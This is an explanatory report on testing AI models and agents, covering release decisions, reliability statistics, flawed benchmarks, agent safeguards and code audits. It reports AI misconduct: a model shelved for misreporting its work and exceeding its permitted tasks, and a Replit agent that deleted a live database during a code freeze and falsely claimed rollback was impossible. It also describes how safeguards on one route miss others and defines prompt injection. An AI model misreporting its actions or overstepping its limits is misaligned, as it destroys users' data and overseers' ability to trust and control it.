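Anthropic could confirm immediately that the software serving the models was unaffected. In 2025 it had needed weeks to find faults in that software, so its tests there may have improved, although Anthropic doesn't credit them for the quick confirmation. The new faults were in the layers that Ma and colleagues separate from the model, where ordinary code manages the conversation and assembles the prompt. The 2025 remedies mostly did not cover those layers.

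Anthropic again had trouble distinguishing the reports from normal variation, and its evaluations did not at first reproduce the problem. Human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff had all failed to catch the deletion bug. Two unrelated experiments then made it harder to reproduce. Some customers cancelled their subscriptions, and Fortune (2026) quotes one who did not trust that Anthropic had fixed everything.

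The company responded by requiring more of its staff to use the same version as customers. It now tests every change to Claude Code's system prompt on each model with a broad set of evaluations, and removes lines one at a time to measure their effect. It also uses a waiting period and a gradual release for changes that might reduce quality. Waiting helps reveal faults like the deletion bug, which appears only after a session has been idle for an hour.

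A clearer test of OpenAI's commitment to block releases over behaviour came in September 2026, a few days before the month in which GPT-6.1 Astra was due out. OpenAI cancelled the release because the model had been more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes misreported what it had done and went beyond the tasks it had permission to carry out, according to Rai (2026) in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI planned to look for the cause and keep using the same base model, with further training to reward the right behaviour.

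### Choosing the blocking results in advance

A team can't block every release that scores worse on something. If it runs 100 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, an unchanged model will fail about five of them. The team has to choose which measures can block a release, how large a drop it will tolerate, and which older version to compare with. To test for flattery, it might collect 500 prompts in which users describe harmful plans and block any version that endorses more than 2% of the plans. It can also let expert testers delay a release while someone turns their objection into a test.

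In October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model for ChatGPT's free users, to make its answers shorter and less flattering. The new version made more factual errors than the one from three weeks earlier on all six of OpenAI's measures, but fewer than the August model, GPT-5.6 Luna. A rule against any increase in errors would have blocked the update if the comparison was with the version it replaced, but not if it was with the August model.

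Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that OpenAI released the update and published the results. Answers to a set of health questions became about 12% shorter on average, and the length-adjusted score fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100. On the harder questions it fell from 27.2 to 22.8. On a mental-health test the score dropped by about three points, with a standard error of about one point for the new version. OpenAI's release note gave no comparative figures for flattery, so users could see how much accuracy had fallen but not how much flattery had.

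## Customer-service and computer-use agents measured over repeated runs

An agent with access to a booking system can mislead a customer, as a chatbot can, but it can also cancel the customer's flight, so developers first test agents on the database of an invented company. Sierra, which builds customer-service agents, released a widely used test of this kind, τ-bench (tau-bench), in June 2024, covering an airline and an online shop.

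In one airline task, a customer, Mia Li, wants to fly to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles on the same day. If the airline can't change her booking, she wants the agent to cancel it and make a new one. A language model plays Mia, following written instructions that the agent cannot see. The agent has tools for finding, booking, changing and cancelling flights. Its policy forbids changing basic economy tickets or cancelling them more than 24 hours after booking. Mia's ticket turns out to be basic economy, bought 21 hours ago, so the agent may cancel it and book again.

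At the end of each run, software compares the database with the state that the correct actions would have produced. In some tasks, it also checks whether the agent gave the customer specific information. The run passes or fails as a whole, and the agent's politeness does not affect the result.

This test oracle is firmer than a judgement about text, but it can pass an agent for the wrong reason. In τ²-bench, a later version, *Veritas* (2026) counts 24 airline tasks whose reference solution leaves the database unchanged. An agent that correctly refuses a request leaves it unchanged, but so does one that breaks down before doing anything.

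### Succeeding once or succeeding every time

Suppose two agents each succeed in 80% of their runs. Agent A always handles the same 80 out of 100 kinds of request and always fails on the other 20. Agent B fails one time in five on every kind of request. An operator can send the 20 kinds that A fails on to human staff, but cannot predict which customers will get the wrong refund from B.

Two further measures separate these agents. For a task with success rate p, pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed:

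pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

The tester calculates pass@k and pass^k for each task, then averages each measure over the tasks. Over eight attempts, agent A scores 80% on both measures, while agent B has a pass@8 above 99.99% and a pass^8 of 17%. A programmer who can run an agent's code and retry when it fails may care most about pass@k. For refunds, pass^k is more useful because every customer with the same request should get the right result.

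In practice the tester does not know p. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs, the standard estimators are

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and is zero if b is larger than a.

If an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs of a task, its pass@8 is 100%, because only two runs failed and any eight of the ten must include a success. Its pass^8 is 1/45, or about 2.2%, because only one of the 45 ways to choose eight runs from the ten avoids both failures. Treating 0.8 as the true success rate instead gives a pass^8 of 0.8⁸, or about 17%.

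Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, explain the difference. The estimator selects distinct runs from those observed, while the shortcut, 0.8⁸, amounts to drawing from the ten runs with replacement, so that one lucky run can count several times. If the true rate really is 80%, then 17% is the right answer and 2.2% is much too low. The estimator makes up for this in other samples, while the shortcut is too high on average:

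| Successes in 10 runs | Chance of this result if the true rate is 80% | Estimator for pass^8 | Shortcut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10.7% | 100% | 100% |
| 9 | 26.8% | 20% | 43% |
| 8 | 30.2% | 2.2% | 17% |
| 7 or fewer | 32.2% | 0% | 6% or less |
| Average over many samples | | 17% | 29% |

Ten runs are far too few to estimate pass^8 for one task. Eight successes in ten are compatible, at 95% confidence, with true success rates from about 44% to 97%, which correspond to a pass^8 from 0.2% to 82%. Averaging over 100 tasks like this one reduces the estimator's standard error to about 3 percentage points, but the shortcut remains 12 points too high.

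More runs are also no substitute for more tasks. Milletarì and Kundu give the variance of an average success rate over M tasks with N runs each as

(v + q/N) / M,

where v is the variance of the true success rates between tasks and q is the average of p(1 − p). Extra runs reduce only the second term. In their simulated example with 20 tasks and 20 runs each, the average was 48% with a standard error of 7.3 points. Treating all 400 runs as separate tasks gave 2.5 points, which is far too confident if the 20 tasks are meant to represent everything customers might ask.

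### How far a score moves between runs

Most published scores for agents come from a single run of each task. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much such a score depends on luck. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent must fix a reported problem in an open-source Python project and pass the project's unit tests. They ran each task ten times with every combination of three models, two harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools during a test) and two temperature settings, for a total of 60,000 runs.

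The highest and lowest of the ten scores for the same set-up differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the spread, and it made one model perform worse. DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at its usual temperature and 20.4% at zero. Pairs of runs often diverged within the first few per cent of their text and then tried different solutions.

With a standard deviation of 1.5 points per run, two single-run scores have to differ by about 4 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. If each score is the average of ten runs, a difference of 1.3 points is enough. Many papers report improvements of two or three points from single runs.

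The harness affected the score much more than chance did. Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the tasks in a minimal harness that the researchers wrote and 34.9% in another, so a score measures the model and harness together.

In the second harness, DeepSWE-preview had an average success rate of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If every task had been equally hard for it, pass@5 would have been 88% and pass^5 only 0.5%. The agent therefore resembles a mixture of A and B. It solves some tasks almost every time, others almost never, and a large group in between only some of the time.

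Training can shrink that group without enabling the agent to do anything new. Milletarì and Kundu compared a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning on about 500 business tasks. The average success rate rose clearly, for example from 48% to 62% on the banking tasks. But pass@5 showed no significant overall improvement, and pass@20 was almost unchanged. The training seems mainly to have made the model succeed more often on tasks it could already solve sometimes. The success rate rose on 69 of the 104 banking tasks and fell on 28, though many of these changes were small enough to be chance.

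### Twelve measures of reliability

Success rates omit things an operator would want to know, such as whether the agent copes with a rephrased request. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) surveyed practice in aviation, nuclear power, car making and process control, and grouped their findings under four headings. Consistency means behaving the same way each time, robustness means coping with changed conditions, predictability means the ability to tell when failure is likely, and safety, in their narrow sense, means that failures do limited harm.

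They defined twelve measures, all running from 0 to 1. These are some of them, with invented examples:

| Dimension | What it measures | Formula | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency | Same outcome each time | Average over tasks of (2p − 1)² | 0.36 if p = 0.8 on every task |
| Consistency | Steady use of time and money | exp(−average of standard deviation / mean) | 0.61 if the standard deviation is half the mean |
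| Robustness | Coping with rephrased requests | Success rate with rephrasing / normal success rate, at most 1 | 0.75 if success falls from 80% to 60% |
| Predictability | Quality of stated confidence (Brier score) | 1 − average of (confidence − result)² | 0.67 if the agent is always 90% confident and succeeds 60% of the time |
| Safety | Rule-breaking and its severity | 1 − share of tasks with a violation × average severity | 0.95 if 10% of tasks have violations of severity 0.5 |

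Outcome consistency is 1 for an agent that always succeeds or always fails, and 0 for one that succeeds 50% of the time. Agent A would score 1 and agent B 0.36. Two other measures compare the steps an agent takes across runs. For example, an agent might look up the customer, then the booking, then cancel in one run, and look up the booking before the customer in another. Because the actions are the same but their order differs, it scores 1 for its choice of actions and 1/3 for their sequence.

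Predictability also has several parts. An agent that is always 60% confident and succeeds 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but users can't tell from its confidence which tasks it is likely to fail. Rabanser and colleagues separately measure discrimination, which is whether an agent's confidence is higher on the tasks where it succeeds.

The overall score excludes safety because an average can hide a rare disaster. The safety formula has a milder form of the same problem, because it gives 0.95 both when 10% of tasks have violations of severity 0.5 and when 5% have violations of the highest severity.

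The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The tasks came from τ-bench and from GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. Each agent attempted each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. The researchers then rephrased every task in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed details such as date formats and the names of data fields. After each attempt, the agent rated its own confidence, and a language model judged whether the agent had broken any rules.

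Overall reliability improved only slightly over the 24 months, moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, although the models became much more accurate. Agents still often failed tasks they had solved in another run. They usually chose similar actions each time but varied the order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

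Most agents handled tool failures and data format changes well, but many did worse when someone rephrased the request. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, while discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. The newest models also broke fewer rules. Wrong charges or refunds were the most common violation throughout.

The consistency scores are probably too high. With five runs, a task with a true success rate of 80% gets an average score of 0.49 instead of 0.36, for the same reason that raising an observed success rate to the eighth power overestimates, on average, the chance of eight straight successes. Rabanser and colleagues add that temperature zero may make agents look more reliable than they are in use. They also tested only one harness for each benchmark, and their airline test had just 26 tasks, so one task changes the success rate by almost four percentage points.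 The overall score weights its components equally, but other researchers could reasonably choose different weights.

### Whether better models will solve the problem

Reliability needs separate study because two agents with the same success rate below 100% can differ as much as A and B do. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfect agent would not need such study, since an agent that always succeeds is automatically consistent and can safely express complete confidence. But they point out that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep writing harder ones.

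Agents become more consistent as their success rate rises. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time on every task has a pass^8 (the chance of succeeding in all eight runs) of 92%, and one that succeeds 99.9% of the time has a pass^8 of 99%. But even a perfect benchmark score wouldn't establish that the agent is robust, since customers may phrase their requests in ways the benchmark doesn't include. And at a 99% success rate, a company with 10,000 requests a day would still have 100 failures a day and would want to know how serious they were.

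Another objection is that consistency is sometimes undesirable. A brainstorming tool that always produced the same ideas would get a high consistency score but be of little use. Rabanser and colleagues answer that users can drop the measures that don't suit their purpose.

### Agents that work from screenshots

A computer-use agent views screenshots and responds by clicking and typing, so it can operate programs that have no API. The usual benchmark is OSWorld, where agents carry out tasks in office programs, web browsers and the operating system. Some agents now complete more of these tasks than people do.

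Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, ran one strong agent, built on GPT-5, ten times on each task. It succeeded at least once on about 78% of the tasks, but in all ten runs on only about 36%. They then changed one factor at a time to look for the cause of this inconsistency.

Randomness in the model explained only part of the variation between runs. When three smaller models were run with the temperature set to zero and the effects of batching removed, the share of tasks solved in all three runs (pass^3) rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for a Qwen model. Even then, OpenCUA's average success rate was 25.9%, well above its pass^3, so something outside the model still varied between runs.

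Cosmetic changes to the screen lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass^3 from 61.2% to 55.7%. GPT-5's score dropped less, and that drop could be due to chance. Kimi 2.5's score hardly changed.

Unclear instructions mattered more. The researchers rewrote the tasks to state exactly what the scoring software would check. In separate experiments, they gave the agent up to five retries, either without useful feedback or with a simulated user explaining what was wrong. These are the resulting pass^3 scores:

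| Model | Original instructions | Clarified instructions | Retries without explanation | Retries with explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 45.4% | 57.6% | 55.7% | 63.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2% | 67.3% | 66.8% | 70.6% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 35.7% | 38.2% | 49.6% | 63.4% |

Some of the apparent unreliability therefore comes from agents choosing between reasonable readings of a vague request when the scoring software accepts only one. Operators would probably see smaller gains, because both the clarifications and the explanations drew on the scoring software. Real users know what they want but may not notice that the agent has misunderstood, and retrying does not help once the agent has sent the wrong email.

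To check whether such differences were more than chance, the researchers compared the same tasks before and after each change. If b tasks became consistently solved and c tasks stopped being so, McNemar's test calculates

(b − c)² / (b + c).

With 30 gains and 10 losses, the test statistic is 10, above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. The test ignores tasks whose status stayed the same, which makes it a convenient regression test for a new version of an agent.

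### When the answer key is wrong

All these measures depend on correct scoring. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the original 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors, according to an audit in *SABER*, a paper from Amazon by Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025).

In one faulty task, the answer key required the agent to send a customer a 150-dollar certificate for a delayed flight. The airline's policy allows this only after the customer changes or cancels the booking, which this customer did not want to do, so an agent that followed the policy failed. In a shop task, the key required exchanging a product for the identical product, which the shop's policy forbids. Other keys listed only one of several valid results, such as a booking with no checked bags when three free bags would also have complied.

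Many of the simulated customers' instructions were also too vague. In 31 of the 50 airline tasks and 53 of the 115 shop tasks, they lacked a necessary detail, such as which of two credit cards to use. Cuadron and colleagues corrected the keys, completed the instructions and tested three models on both versions, averaging three runs:

| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Shop, original | Shop, corrected |
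| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3 | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |

GPT-5 moved from last place to first on the airline tasks after they were corrected. The six-point spread between the models on the original tasks could have been due to chance, but the 20-point spread on the corrected tasks could not. The original scores would have given a company almost no useful information for choosing a model. Some of the increase in scores may come from the fuller instructions, which make the tasks easier as well as fairer.

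Wrong answer keys distort reliability measures too. When Rabanser and colleagues compared results on all 50 tasks with results on the 26 sound ones, predictability improved most on the sound tasks. An agent that solves a task correctly and reports high confidence looks overconfident if the key is wrong. Consistency didn't reliably improve, which makes sense because an agent that fails against a wrong key every time counts as perfectly consistent.

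Cuadron and colleagues also found that failures were concentrated in the steps that change the database, which made up only 14% to 18% of all steps. For Claude Sonnet 4 on the airline tasks, each extra or missing change cut the odds of success by 96%, compared with 19% for each extra or missing lookup. This difference is partly built into the test, since the score depends on the database, but it suggests putting a safeguard before each database change. When they made Qwen3 ask the customer for confirmation before each change, reminded it of the rules and trimmed its conversation history, its score on the corrected airline tasks rose from 58.5% to 78.2%.

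Correcting a benchmark once may not be enough. People had already checked the tasks in SWE-bench Verified when OpenAI published it in August 2024. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended that developers stop relying on it. OpenAI had audited the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of these, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, had tests that rejected working solutions. If correct solutions can't pass those tests, the highest score a model can legitimately reach is about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. Models had also seen some of the tasks and solutions in training, so a higher score could reflect memorization. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". The faulty tests don't undermine Bjarnason and colleagues' finding about luck,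 because a test that rejects every solution gives the same result in every run.

Other benchmarks needed similar repairs. In May 2026, Terminal-Bench (2026), which tests agents on a computer's command line, corrected 28 of its 89 tasks, and one agent's score rose by 12.1%. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), which adds emotional customers to tests like τ-bench, reviewed all 580 of its tasks by hand before release and found 101 that needed correcting. It also had a person attempt selected tasks that every model had failed, to confirm that they were solvable. An easier check is to run the reference solutions against the benchmark's own tests. *Veritas* did this for 66 tasks from a later version of Terminal-Bench, and the reference solution failed on 22, though the researchers' set-up may have been the cause.

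### From a benchmark to one company's agent

Sierra has since merged the corrections into a new version, τ³-bench. Many came from the Amazon audit and several from Anthropic, according to Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*. Leading models now routinely pass more than 80% of the older tasks, so the new version adds harder ones. In a banking test, the agent must find the relevant rules in 698 documents before it acts. Sierra reported that when the test came out in March 2026, the best model succeeded on 25.5% of first attempts and had a pass^4 of 9.3%. Giving it exactly the documents it needed raised the success rate only to about 40%, so searching was not the only difficulty.

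Another addition tests agents that talk on the telephone. Voice agents completed up to 51% of tasks with clear sound and no interruptions, and up to 38% with background noise, accents and callers who interrupted. Text agents with reasoning completed about 85%. The most common problem came at the start of the call, when the agent had to identify the customer. If an agent mishears one letter of a confirmation code, it can't identify the customer, and every later step fails.

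An agent's measured success rate can also depend on the simulated customer. In *AgentWorld*, Agarwal, Das and colleagues (2026) gave simulated customers different personalities and found that an agent's success rate on the same task varied between 50% and 100%. They ran only 19 simulations across five tasks, so a single run could account for the difference. Even so, a company whose customers are often angry or vague should include such customers in its tests.

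An operator needs this kind of evidence about its own agent, with its own tools and permissions. Component tests can check each tool separately, but not what the agent decides to do with it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a draft for banks and their regulators, proposes a standard way to state what the evidence covers. The statement would cover how much the agent does without approval, its operational design domain, the actions it may and may not take, and the controls that contain it. For a refund agent, the evidence might cover refunds of up to 200 euros on orders placed in one country, with a person approving anything larger.

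Each statement would also set minimum results, and a safety failure would block the statement however high the average success rate was. The statement would expire after a set period or when something important changed. A new model version, an extra tool or wider database access could void it, and the company would then have to repeat at least some of the tests.

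## How agent software is tested: 157 open-source projects

A rule that a person must approve refunds above 200 euros works only if the software around the model enforces it. Developers can test most of that software with conventional methods. Many agents are open source, so anyone can check how thoroughly their developers have tested that software.

Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, reviewed 157 open-source agent projects. They searched the code-sharing site GitHub for terms such as "AI agent" and "coding agent", and followed links from related projects. When they repeated the searches in May 2026, they got 5,852 results, including duplicates. To qualify, a project needed at least 100 stars (a rough measure of popularity), a connection to a language model, and some way for the model to act, such as editing files,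 running commands or operating a browser. Of the projects they reviewed, 72 write code or automate other software work, and the rest are mostly personal assistants, research tools and browser agents.

The reviewers read each project's code, settings, documentation and tests, and sorted what they found into four layers:

| Layer | What they recorded | One result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Routes to action | Ways for the agent to affect files, accounts or other systems | 148 projects let the model influence commands run on the computer |
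| Safeguards | Approval, access rules, sandboxes (restricted areas that contain a program's effects) | Of those 148 projects, 137 have some form of approval and 103 have a sandbox |
| Tests | Ordinary tests, security tests, evaluations, simulated attacks | 137 of the 157 have ordinary tests |
| Risk scenarios | Chains of ordinary steps that could end in a harmful action | In 123 projects, an action checked in one mode might be reachable through another |

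Dai and colleagues recorded which mechanisms exist but did not test whether they work. The "approval" category is broad and includes both API access tokens and questions to the user before a command runs. The risk scenarios deserve a closer look, but the researchers did not confirm any of them as vulnerabilities. They also did not measure how often two reviewers would classify the same code the same way.

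### One deletion, four routes

The central finding is that a safeguard on one route often does not cover other routes to the same action. Suppose a coding agent can delete a file called `customers.csv` in four ways (the example is invented):

| Route | Check | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delete tool, used from the chat window | Asks the user | The file stays until the user agrees |
| Delete tool, used in an overnight job | Skips the question because nobody is there | The file is gone |
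| The command `rm customers.csv` | Blocks only commands that use the network | The file is gone |
| File tool added by a plugin | None | The file is gone |

A tester who tries only the chat window will report that deletion needs approval, and will miss any other route that skips it. Many routes can also be unguarded even when a high percentage of projects are recorded as having approval, because a reviewer who looks for an approval mechanism will count the project once they find one.

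Dai and colleagues recommend attaching each control to the action or data it protects, so that it applies on every route. In the example, the developers could move the approval check into the function that deletes files. That would cover the overnight job, but the `rm` command and possibly the plugin would bypass the function. To block those routes, the developers could run the agent under an operating-system account without permission to delete files in that folder. For each route, they would then add a test that attempts the deletion without approval and fails if the file disappears.

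Few projects test their limits this systematically. Of the 157 projects, 95 (60.5%) have security or safety tests, and 78 (49.7%) have evaluations, benchmarks or simulated attacks. Some of these tests are quite specific. For example, tests for Browser Use, a browser agent, check that it can't reach a blocked site through an address that contains misleading login text.

Only eight projects (5.1%) test for prompt injection or similar attacks. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page, file or message, hoping the model will follow them. Among the projects where the reviewers saw a way for such text to lead to an action, 97.8% had no such test.

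### A refund test without a language model

Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026), in *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*, describe a way to test the code around a model with ordinary tools. They work at BMW and Amazon Web Services, and their method has three parts:

1. Record every step of a run, including each tool call and its arguments. This record is called a trace.
2. Replace the language model with a stand-in, or mock, that returns prepared replies.
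3. Write assertions about the trace, which are statements that must be true for the test to pass.

In a simple test for a refund agent, the software must send any refund above 200 euros to a person for approval:

```python
def test_large_refund_needs_approval():
    model = FixedReplies(
        call("look_up_order", order="A17"),
        call("refund", order="A17", euros=250),
        text("A colleague will check your refund."),
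    )
    trace = run_agent(model, "Please refund order A17.")

    assert trace.calls("look_up_order") == [{"order": "A17"}]
    assert trace.calls("request_approval") == [
        {"order": "A17", "euros": 250}]
    assert trace.calls("pay_out") == []
```

The first prepared reply requests an order lookup, which the software runs on a test database. The second requests a refund of 250 euros, and the software should create an approval request without paying anything. The third is the message to the customer.

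Suppose a programmer stores the limit as 20,000 cents but compares it with the amount in euros. Since 250 is less than 20,000, the software pays the refund immediately and the last two assertions fail. The test would also catch a fault that drops the order number from the approval request. A careful tester would add a refund of exactly 200 euros, which should go through, for the same reason that the parking function needed a test at 30 minutes. These tests run quickly, incur no model fees and give the same result every time, so a team can repeat them after every change to the code.

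### What a fixed reply leaves out

The stand-in requests 250 euros whatever the database returns, so the test would still pass if order A17 had cost 40 euros. The test can't check whether the real model would look up the order, work out the right amount or obey a customer who writes "the manager has already approved this". If the team switches to a worse model, every test with fixed replies will still pass because none of them runs the model.

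Kohl and colleagues therefore use the real model for part of some tests. In one test of a prototype assistant for drivers, prepared replies take the conversation through a vehicle check. The driver then asks for winter tyres, and the real model responds. The assertions check that the agent booked an appointment and gave winter tyres as the reason. They don't check the wording of its answer, so the same assertions work in German or Chinese. The team has to repeat the test because the real model can produce different results each time. Kohl and colleagues say the method helped their developers find the causes of failures faster, but they did not compare them with a team working without it.

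A tester can also replace too much. Chawla and Koul (2026) built a tool, described in *Chronicle*, that records a failed run and lets a developer choose which steps to replay from the recording and which to run again with new code. They tried it on six small agents with typical failures. In one, a customer wants to sell about $1,000 worth of shares, but the agent sells 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000.

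To see what the tests could catch, the researchers made 192 versions of the corrected tools, each with one small deliberate fault, such as a changed comparison or number. The tests caught none of the faults when every step, including the tool's response, came from the recording, because the faulty code never ran. The tests caught 51 when the tool ran live and only the model's first reply was set in advance.

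Of the other 141 faults, 110 made no difference for the recorded input, so no test built from these recordings could have caught them. The remaining 31 changed details that the assertions deliberately ignored, such as a status label. None of the 141 let the recorded unsafe action through. However, Chawla and Koul wrote the incidents, corrections and tests themselves, and simulated the models. The results therefore show that the method works on suitable cases, but give little indication of how many faults it would find in a large product.

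The opposite arrangement tests a new model. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a system that gives a new model the tool results recorded during an old model's investigations and compares the two models' conclusions. This requires no calls to live systems, but if the new model requests information that the old one didn't, the recording won't contain it.

Prepared replies also have to be realistic. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) examined ten large agent projects, all of which use stand-ins for the model. It focused on code that depends on the model's output, such as code that reads a tool request or decides what to do next. On average, the projects' tests ran only 44% of the lines in this code and caught 34% of deliberately planted faults.

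Results vary widely between projects. In Kimi Code, a programming agent, the tests ran 93% of these lines and caught 71% of the faults, compared with 5% and 4% in RD-Agent, a research agent. Kimi Code's developers have built reusable helpers that produce valid model replies for many situations, along with stand-ins for the servers and tools the agent uses. Without such helpers, a developer testing what happens after a tool fails has to construct the whole preceding conversation by hand.

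Xiong and colleagues also sampled 700 decision points in this code, such as whether a tool is allowed. Tests exercised every outcome for half of the 30 decisions that enforce a policy, but for only 14% of those that coordinate the agent's steps and 18% of those that handle errors. A policy check is easy to test because a tester can set its result to yes or no. The researchers then built a test generator that looks up the data formats and conditions each part of the code requires. It found 122 faults in current versions of the agents. Of these, 88 were previously unknown, and developers had confirmed 69 by the time the paper was submitted.

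Agent frameworks record tool calls in different formats, so a test written for one may not work with another. Wattamwar, Anandani and Kakirwar (2026) propose a common interface for these records in *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)*, but the design is early and they have yet to validate it.

### An instruction is not a permission

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. He had ordered a freeze on all changes, and by SaaStr's count, his instructions included eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent still deleted the live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

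The agent also wrote that a rollback would not work, but Lemkin recovered the data himself (Fortune, 2025). When he questioned the agent, it wrote that it had panicked on seeing empty query results. That explanation isn't good evidence of the cause, because a model generates explanations the same way as its other text, and this agent had just been wrong about the rollback.

An instruction is part of the text from which the model calculates its next tokens, so eleven warnings may make a delete command much less likely, but they can't rule it out. A permission is enforced outside the model. If the agent's database account has no right to delete, the database rejects any delete command the model produces. Replit's set-up made this restriction difficult because the app used one database for both development and live data. The agent needed to change the development data to do its job, and the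 same access let it delete the live records.

The permission and the instruction also need different tests. To test the permission, an engineer can log in with the agent's account, try to delete a record from a protected test database, and check that the database rejects the command. This takes one attempt per kind of command and no language model. To test the instruction, the engineer has to run the agent many times in varied situations. If 300 runs produced no violations, that would show only that the violation rate is probably below 1% in situations like those tested.

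Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". He announced automatic separation of development and live databases, better rollback and a planning mode for discussing a project without risking changes to it. He also promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation, according to NDTV. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes the separate databases as a beta release. SaaStr welcomed the changes but noted that the planning mode would not truly enforce a code freeze.

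According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the live database and can access it only through a read-only copy. The agent's changes can still reach the live database indirectly. When a user publishes a new version of an app, Replit applies structural changes from the development database to the live one, so if the agent has removed a table during development, publishing could remove it from the live database too. Replit flags changes that could delete data, offers a test on a temporary copy, and waits for the user's approval. A tester should check this route separately from the agent's direct access.

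Permissions also can't prevent every mistake. A refund agent allowed to pay up to 200 euros could pay the wrong customer, so the quality of its instructions still matters.

### Nine audits of one set of prompts

The instructions for a multi-agent system can run to thousands of lines and contain the same kinds of fault as code. *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (Calboreanu, 2026) describes a system of seven Claude agents that process software tickets. Each agent has its own prompt file, and all seven share an eighth file of common rules. The eight files total about 7,152 lines.

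Calboreanu had other Claude agents audit these files against a checklist covering matters such as version numbers, field names, permissions and contradictions. He corrected the defects after each round and repeated the audit. Nine rounds over about five weeks found 51 defects:

| Rounds | Files read together | Defects found in each round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 15, 8 |
| 3 | 1 or 2 | 12 |
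| 4 and 5 | 2 or 3 | 2, 8 |
| 6 to 9 | All 8 | 1, 4, 1, 0 |

The audit did not find the most serious defect until round 8. One agent's prompt had it write a field called `priority_score`, but the next agent's prompt had it read `fix_priority`. The second agent could have sorted its work by an empty field without an error message. Each file looked correct on its own, so an audit of one file at a time could not have found the mismatch. Corrections also created new defects. Removing an outdated setting in round 5 made a change history entry wrong, which the audit caught in round 6.

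The count reached zero, but this is weak evidence that the audits had found everything. It rose twice in the first five rounds and again in round 7. The auditors also read more files together as the study went on, so the counts reflect changes in the audit as well as in the prompts. Calboreanu stopped after one clean round but recommends that others require two in a row.

A smaller experiment suggests why. He planted five defects in a set of four short files and had models from four companies each audit them three times. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro found all five every time. Claude Opus 4.8 missed a mismatch between files in one of its three runs, and Grok 4.3 missed one outdated reference in all three. If an auditor has a one-in-three chance of missing the last remaining defect, a single round will come back clean a third of the time with the defect still there, and two rounds will both come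 back clean a ninth of the time if the misses are independent. Grok's results show that they may not be, so a second model is a better check than a second run of the same one.

Even a perfect audit would show only that the files agree with each other. Calboreanu did not measure whether the 51 corrections changed what the agents did. For field names, a conventional check would be more dependable than another audit. The developers could list the permitted names in one shared file and have a program reject any message between agents that uses any other name.

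## Robot arms that follow written instructions

An agent that issues refunds acts through tool calls, which software can record and compare with a rule. A robot arm acts by moving, and it is harder to say whether a movement was right. Many newer arms run on a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Given the instruction "pick the apple", the system repeats three steps:

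1. The software passes the model the latest camera image, the instruction and the arm's present position.
2. The model outputs a chunk, which is a short series of actions. An action is typically seven numbers: three to shift the hand, three to rotate it and one to open or close the gripper.
3. The arm carries out the chunk, and the camera takes a new image.

A chunk contains four actions in some models and 50 in others. With long chunks, the arm may reach for where the apple was before it rolled away. Some models generate each chunk by refining random numbers in several passes, so the same scene can lead to different movements.

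Developers do much of their testing in simulation, where the software knows the exact position of every object. Under a common goal check for picking, a run passes if the arm lifts the right object at least 2 cm and keeps it there for five consecutive frames. The check measures nothing else, so an arm still passes if it knocks over a glass on the way, takes a long detour, or drops the object on the sixth frame.

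### Random changes to the scene

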